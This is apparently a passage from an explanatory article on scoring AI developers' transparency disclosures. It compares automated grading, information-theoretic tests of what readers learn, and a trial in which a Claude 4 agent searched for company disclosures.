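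Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety tests, but often in little depth. A yes-or-no checklist that required only a mention would not have distinguished these brief mentions from detailed accounts.

The system's overall scores are harder to interpret. Leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%. On the Index, xAI scored 14 and Anthropic 46. Part of the gap may come from newer models, but the two systems also weight topics very differently. Risks, safety tests and mitigations make up 49% of the Atlas score. Training data, hardware, software and energy together make up 20%, so a company could reach 80% without disclosing anything about them. The 2023 critics objected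 to a similar emphasis in the Index, and compared it to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

Automatic grading is also cheap enough to make scores easy to game. Mamirov and colleagues offer a live dashboard on which developers can see their scores and find gaps. A company could rewrite a page, have the system grade it again for a few cents, and repeat until the label changed from "mentioned" to "detailed". They report that the system works on many kinds of model, but this does not test whether its labels match those of human experts. For now, automatic grading seems better suited to finding vague passages for a person to read than to ranking companies.

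### Testing what readers learn

The most direct method would be to score disclosures with a reader test like the one suggested earlier for checking the Index. A scorer could ask forecasters to estimate a model's training compute before and after they read a disclosure. If their estimates didn't change, the disclosure didn't help them estimate compute, however many items it covered.

Information theory provides a unit for the improvement. One bit is the amount of information that halves the range of possible values. If all values in a range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the gain is:

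gain in bits = log₂(width of the range before / width of the range after)

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a model took between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a range 2 units wide on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The forecaster then uses Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 4 to narrow it to between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 0.21 units wide. The new range is about 9.5 times narrower on that scale, a gain of 3.2 bits.

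The same calculation works for other kinds of disclosure. The chip count example below uses the 16,000 A100s that Meta reported for Llama 2 and assumes that training took between one week and three months.

| Disclosure | Range afterwards (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 10^24 to 10^26 | 0 bits |
| Number and type of chips, but no training time | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 bits |
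| GPU-hours and type of chip | 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.2 bits |
| A FLOP figure accurate to within 5% | 5% either side of the figure | 5.5 bits |

This ranking suits forecasters much better than the Index does, because the Index gives credit for disclosing the chip count but not the GPU-hours.

The method also shows that a broad range on an official form can provide little information. If a forecaster thought a model's text data was between 1 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, learning that it was in the EU form's top band, above 10 trillion, would add only one bit.

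### Why the true answer matters

Measuring only how far a range narrows has a serious flaw, because it can reward false disclosures. If a developer invented a precise compute figure and forecasters believed it, their range would narrow by the full 5.5 bits, and the false figure would score higher than Meta's honest GPU-hours.

The usual remedy is to score readers' estimates against the true value:

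score = log₂(probability given to the true value after reading / probability given to it before)

For a continuous quantity such as compute, these are probability densities. A disclosure scores positively if it moves readers towards the truth and negatively if it moves them away. Suppose a cautious forecaster puts 90% of their belief in the range that a disclosure supports and spreads the other 10% over the original range. If the true value for Llama 4 is within the narrower range, the disclosed GPU-hours score 3.1 bits. If a developer publishes a precise but false figure, and the true value is well outside the range it supports, the figure scores −3.3 bits. Boilerplate still scores zero, so it correctly ranks above misleading disclosure.

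Scoring readers' estimates requires someone to know the true value, and for most closed models only the developer does. The EU's AI Office can demand compute figures privately, so it could in principle score the estimates without publishing the figures. An auditor could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. Either would cost far more than checking a list, and the developer would have to agree to cooperate or be legally required to.

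Fully open models offer an easier way to start. Researchers could give people a written description of OLMo's training data, which is public, and ask them which documents the data contains. They could then check the answers against the data. This would show which kinds of description help readers most, and an index could give those more weight when scoring closed developers. The results might not fully apply to closed developers, because people who publish all their data have little reason to describe it evasively.

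Scorers who don't have the true values might instead measure whether readers agree with one another. This would identify documents that people understand in the same way, but readers may agree because they all believed the same false statement.

Scoring disclosure in bits also requires judgment about what matters. Three bits of information about water use may be less useful to a regulator than one bit about whether the data included pirated books. Someone still has to choose the questions, and companies would probably answer those and neglect the rest. This would be better than gaming a score with boilerplate, because a company could raise its score only by telling readers something they had asked to know.

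### AI agents as readers

Testing people is slow, and few have the expertise to estimate training compute. AI agents could read thousands of documents and answer the same questions about each one. They would also have to be tested without the disclosure, because a model might be able to answer from its training data alone. Developers might learn to write text that persuades an AI reader without informing a person, so humans would have to check a sample of the results.

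In a smaller trial for the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search for information on the six companies whose reports the team compiled itself. The agent and the researchers searched the same kinds of sources, and members of the team then judged which had found more for each indicator.

For each company, the agent missed information that the humans had found on an average of 8 indicators (range 4 to 16) and found more than they did on an average of 13 (range 8 to 17). The agent found more on a larger number of indicators than the humans did for five of the six companies, and the two tied at 16 for Alibaba. The human search had taken weeks of work.

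The agent did much worse on training. For each company, it found more than the team on at most one upstream indicator and missed information on up to eight. It did best on the downstream indicators, adding information on 14 for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. Wan and colleagues think the results differ because facts about training usually require a close reading of a few long documents, while facts about policies are scattered across many web pages. Another likely reason is that there was less to find about training, since Mistral and Midjourney earned no upstream points.

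The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to pick out and discard. An automatic index without that check would have given some companies credit for text that didn't answer the question. Claude 4 dates from 2025, and current agents would probably read long documents better. But the trial tested only whether an agent could find disclosures, not whether it could use them to answer a reader's question. It also covered only six companies, and its judges belonged to the team whose own search was part of the comparison.

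### Costs and coverage

An index could combine these methods by using language models to flag vague passages, having experts grade the answers that matter most, and testing readers on a few important questions each year. The table compares each method on its own.

| Method | Cost | Resistance to boilerplate | Coverage of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking released files | Low to confirm that files exist, higher to run and inspect them | High for weights, code and data; low for documents | Poor, because most get the lowest result |
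| Grading answers on a scale | High, because experts must judge each answer | Moderate; high if there is a strict minimum | Good |
| One score for each question | Moderate to high, because each question needs its own standard | High if the question requires a specific answer | Good, though many scores would be zero |
| Measuring the wording | Very low, a few cents per model | Moderate at first; low once developers know the formula | Good |
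| Testing readers | High with people, lower with AI agents; confirming the true answers adds to both | Very high, because text that teaches readers nothing earns nothing | Limited, because the true answers are often secret |
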